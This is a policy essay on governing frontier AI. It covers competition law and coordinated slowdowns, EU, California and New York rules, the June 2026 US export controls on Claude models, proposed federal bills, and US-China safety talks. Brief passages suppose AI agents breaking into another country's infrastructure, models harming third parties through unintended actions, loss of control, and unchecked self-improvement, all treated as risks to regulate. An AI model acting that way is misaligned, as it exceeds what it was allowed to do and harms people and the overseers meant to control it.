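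Sharing warnings also carries fairly little antitrust risk. In 2014, US competition authorities said that companies could normally exchange technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that similar reasoning could cover flaws in models, incident reports and defensive techniques. That reasoning is less likely to cover release dates, spending on training or the pace of development.

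Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the companies from new rivals. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division has been friendlier, offering to meet any laboratory with a specific concern. Altman said OpenAI could work on safety without waiting for an exemption.

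A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would create a narrow exemption for sharing information about threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). It would give companies more certainty about exchanges that are probably already legal but would not protect an agreement on pace.

Companies also lack up-to-date official guidance. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the US authorities withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026. A private plaintiff may sue even if officials approve an agreement. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether coordinated slowdowns needed special protection.

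Competition law is therefore a small obstacle to common tests and incident reports, but a large one to an agreement between companies on how fast to develop AI. A shared capability threshold falls in between, because it can determine when a company may sell a product. A government could avoid most of this problem by imposing the limit itself, since companies that obey a law are not making a deal with one another.

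### Hassabis's proposed standards body

According to Sharma, the federally supervised industry body that Hassabis proposed in July would test frontier models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe.

A standards body can become powerful if companies cannot do business without joining it. US stockbrokers that deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, a private organisation funded by its members and supervised by a federal commission. FINRA can fine or expel a member, and an expelled broker loses most of its business. An AI standards body could have similar power if, for example, government departments bought only from its members.

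The body could pay specialists well and change its tests without waiting for a legislature. But the leading developers would probably help write its rules. As aicentral points out, a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market. Musk has suggested that competitors review one another's models before release. Competitors have the expertise but also a reason to find fault. Independent testers could reduce this conflict of interest, and the federal supervisor would need the power to overrule the body's members.

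A Chinese developer could decline to adopt the shared standard. It might join if US cloud companies agreed to host only approved models, though people could still download its models' weights and run them on their own machines.

### The laws in Europe, California and New York

The EU's AI Act has the strictest rules now in force for open-weight models. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine those developers a year later. These developers must all publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

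Developers that publish weights under a free licence are exempt from some of the paperwork, unless the model poses a systemic risk. The law therefore treats the strongest open-weight and closed models much alike. It also applies to foreign developers that offer their models in the EU. The Commission can require a developer to withdraw a model, but this does not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

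California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and the law protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Both laws cover open-weight models, but neither requires developers to get permission before publishing the weights.

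Amodei describes both as transparency laws and says the risks now justify more. Under these laws, the developer still decides which risks are acceptable and can treat the legal documents as a formality. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 in addition to its existing safety policy.

A rough estimate of training compute shows which laws could cover Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use. GLM-5.3 uses about 40 billion parameters at a time, so it would reach the EU threshold of 10^25 operations after about 42 trillion tokens and the American thresholds of 10^26 after about 420 trillion. Alibaba said it trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens in 2025. GLM-5.3 may therefore be close to the EU threshold, but it is probably well below the American ones unless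 post-training used many times more compute than training the base model. The Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk because of its abilities, even if it is below the compute threshold.

The penalties differ even more. EU fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. In a hypothetical case, a developer with $30 billion in annual revenue gains $50 million by skipping a test, and regulators catch one such breach in four. The fine would have to exceed $200 million to make skipping the test unprofitable. The EU could fine this company up to $900 million, but the maximum fines per violation in California and New York are far below $200 million.

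The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than five years before it could fine the developer of a general-purpose model. SB 53 took about a year from its introduction to its first day in force. California moved faster partly because SB 53 requires much less than the AI Act.

### Voluntary federal tests

The US has no general federal law on frontier models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 instead called for a voluntary testing framework, which the White House completed by its August deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as assessments of whether advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks.

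The framework reportedly covers only closed models, and the tests leave out biology and loss of control. Amodei wants mandatory testing that includes both risks.

### The June 2026 controls on Claude

The US government had already shown that it could do more than invite companies to take part. On 12 June it imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over national security concerns, and Anthropic disabled both. Two weeks later the government let some trusted US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

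The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls the restrictions on Anthropic's models the first major use of US export controls directly against AI models. In return for the government lifting them, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with officials on protocols for future releases and report malicious activity. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that safety testing was reasonable but that he didn't like "the government picking the customers".

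In the same month, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, which anyone could download. The American order did not affect that model. An attacker who needed only the abilities of Opus 4.6 could therefore use GLM-5.2 instead of Anthropic's newest models.

The controls still withheld a valuable capability for harder attacks, because no open-weight model could replace Mythos 5 in June. By the end of August, GLM-5.3 had closed much of the gap, so the same order would have achieved less. Security teams that relied on the two Claude models also lost access to them, even if they had done nothing wrong.

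Controls on closed models can therefore delay attackers only until an open-weight model catches up. If the controls stay in place after that, attackers can download an equivalent model while lawful customers are still waiting.

The episode also shows how emergency power differs from a standard. The government acted quickly and ended the controls within three weeks, on terms it had negotiated with one company. Other developers could not learn from those terms how dangerous a model has to be before officials restrict it, or what evidence would get it released.

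### What a stronger US law might require

Two days before the order, Amodei published his proposal for a more predictable system, based on aviation regulation. Its mandatory tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

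The government could then block or reverse a release if the model was too dangerous. It could use this power only for the four risks, and the law would include protections against political favouritism. Developers would also have to secure their weights and report incidents promptly.

The power to reverse a release would work only for closed models. The US government could stop an American developer from publishing its weights, but it could not stop Z.ai from doing so in China.

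In November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The first two, risk assessments and outside testing, resemble his June proposal. The other three would require evaluators inside companies, limit how fast AI may improve itself without human involvement, and control the pace of frontier development. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits.

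By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Provides for evaluations but sets no binding federal safety standards |
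| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The MONITOR Act is closest to Amodei's June proposal, and the SAFE AI Act is closest to his November one. None of these is law. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, most of it wouldn't apply to developers until July 2028. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities, they could by then match closed models that had not been released when the law passed.

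Amodei also recognises this delay. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argues that companies should work together on voluntary standards while legislators write the law. This makes sense if legislators can later write the voluntary tests into law. Otherwise, companies would have to build two systems, and they might use the voluntary one to argue against the legal one.

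### Objections to regulation

Most criminals depend on developers for AI, and most developers want lawful customers, investors and cloud services, so a government can put pressure on developers through these. The EU, for example, can fine a foreign developer that sells in Europe. This weakens the most common objection to a law, which is that criminals will ignore it and developers abroad may be out of reach. The objection is much stronger when a developer gives its model weights away and earns nothing in the country concerned.

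Critics also say that regulation favours large companies. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this danger with letting makers of patented drugs design an approval process that generic manufacturers cannot afford. Ferguson makes the same point in the remark about moats. Aidan Gomez of Cohere objects in particular to a few companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

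Legislators can partly address this by exempting small firms, as California does with its $500 million revenue limit. But a small firm can also publish a dangerous model. It would be safer to base the duties on what a model can do and have a public institute pay for the tests. Small developers with dangerous models would then be covered, while those whose models were well below the capability threshold would need only a short evaluation.

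A power to block releases could also give a few officials too much control. Officials already used similar power under the June controls, when they decided which organisations could use Mythos 5. A law could limit this power by requiring published criteria, written reasons, deadlines and a right of appeal. Leaving the decision to the companies also concentrates power, as Gomez argues about an agreement among a few laboratories in one country. Amodei doubts that either governments or companies can safely have full control of AI, and wants checks on both.

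Rules can also become outdated quickly. Drawing on Anthropic's experience, Amodei warns that with a fixed list of requirements, 95% of the compliance effort may go into measures that hardly matter, while some of the largest risks are not on the list. A law is much harder to change than a company's own policy.

Legislators can keep the standard from going out of date by putting its goals in the law and letting a regulator update the tests. The European Commission, for instance, can change the AI Act's compute threshold without new legislation. But a regulator with more freedom to change the rules also has more power to abuse, so protections against favouritism matter more when the law is flexible. Requiring the regulator to review the rules every year or two and give reasons for each change would help keep them current and limit favouritism.

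Even with these replies, regulation has drawbacks. The replies support a law with a narrow purpose, clear limits on officials and duties that depend on the level of danger, but not a general licence for every AI developer.

### International options, from easiest to hardest

National laws leave gaps wherever another country has weaker ones. Amodei's September essay ranks four possible agreements between the United States and its rivals, which the Los Angeles Times lists in order of difficulty:

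1. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons.
2. Testing of models before release, possibly through a global standards body.
3. A speed limit on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves.
4. A substantial slowdown, or even a pause, in all frontier development.

A state gives up little by accepting the ban, because a pandemic could kill its own people too. Common testing is a larger concession, since testers might learn how a rival's best models work. A speed limit would require inspections of research inside the laboratories, and a state that cheated could gain a decisive lead. Amodei compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side with a deterrent. The comparison is imperfect because inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can measure how much of a laboratory's research its AI does.

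The US and Chinese governments have made some progress on the easier measures. In September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). If agents from one country broke into the other's infrastructure, officials could use the channel to explain that it was not a deliberate attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Stephen Wu, an investor, asking how the text will define an incident and who will answer on each side.

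The leaders' November agreement on human involvement in military decisions limits a narrow use, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release. Exchanging methods could lead to common tests, but it doesn't oblige anyone to use them.

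A limit on the pace of AI development looks unlikely. In September, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he put its lead over China at a year or more. US government testers had measured a much shorter lead in cyber capability, about four months over the Chinese model GLM-5.3. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US research organisation, considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

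### What China has said and done

Chinese officials support safety talks but distrust American plans to slow development. Xi told Trump in November that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, described the plan in Amodei's September essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and keep China out of global governance.

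The suspicion has some basis, because Amodei wants cooperation on safety but also wants to deny China advanced chips and preserve the American lead. A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether a common limit would apply equally to both countries or keep China permanently behind. Limits based on what a model can do would be easier to defend as equal treatment than limits based on a company's nationality.

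Chinese developers have done more than their government's public statements require. Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 and helped write a risk framework, while Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship model. Beijing's draft export rules show that it is prepared to control the release of powerful models for its own reasons.

The United States and China could agree on testing without either government having to slow down AI development. Each country could test its own developers' models with methods that both accepted, and share the results without handing over the weights of closed models. Open-weight models would have to be tested before publication. China's participation matters most for these models, because Chinese companies publish the strongest ones and Beijing has the most direct power to make those companies delay a release.
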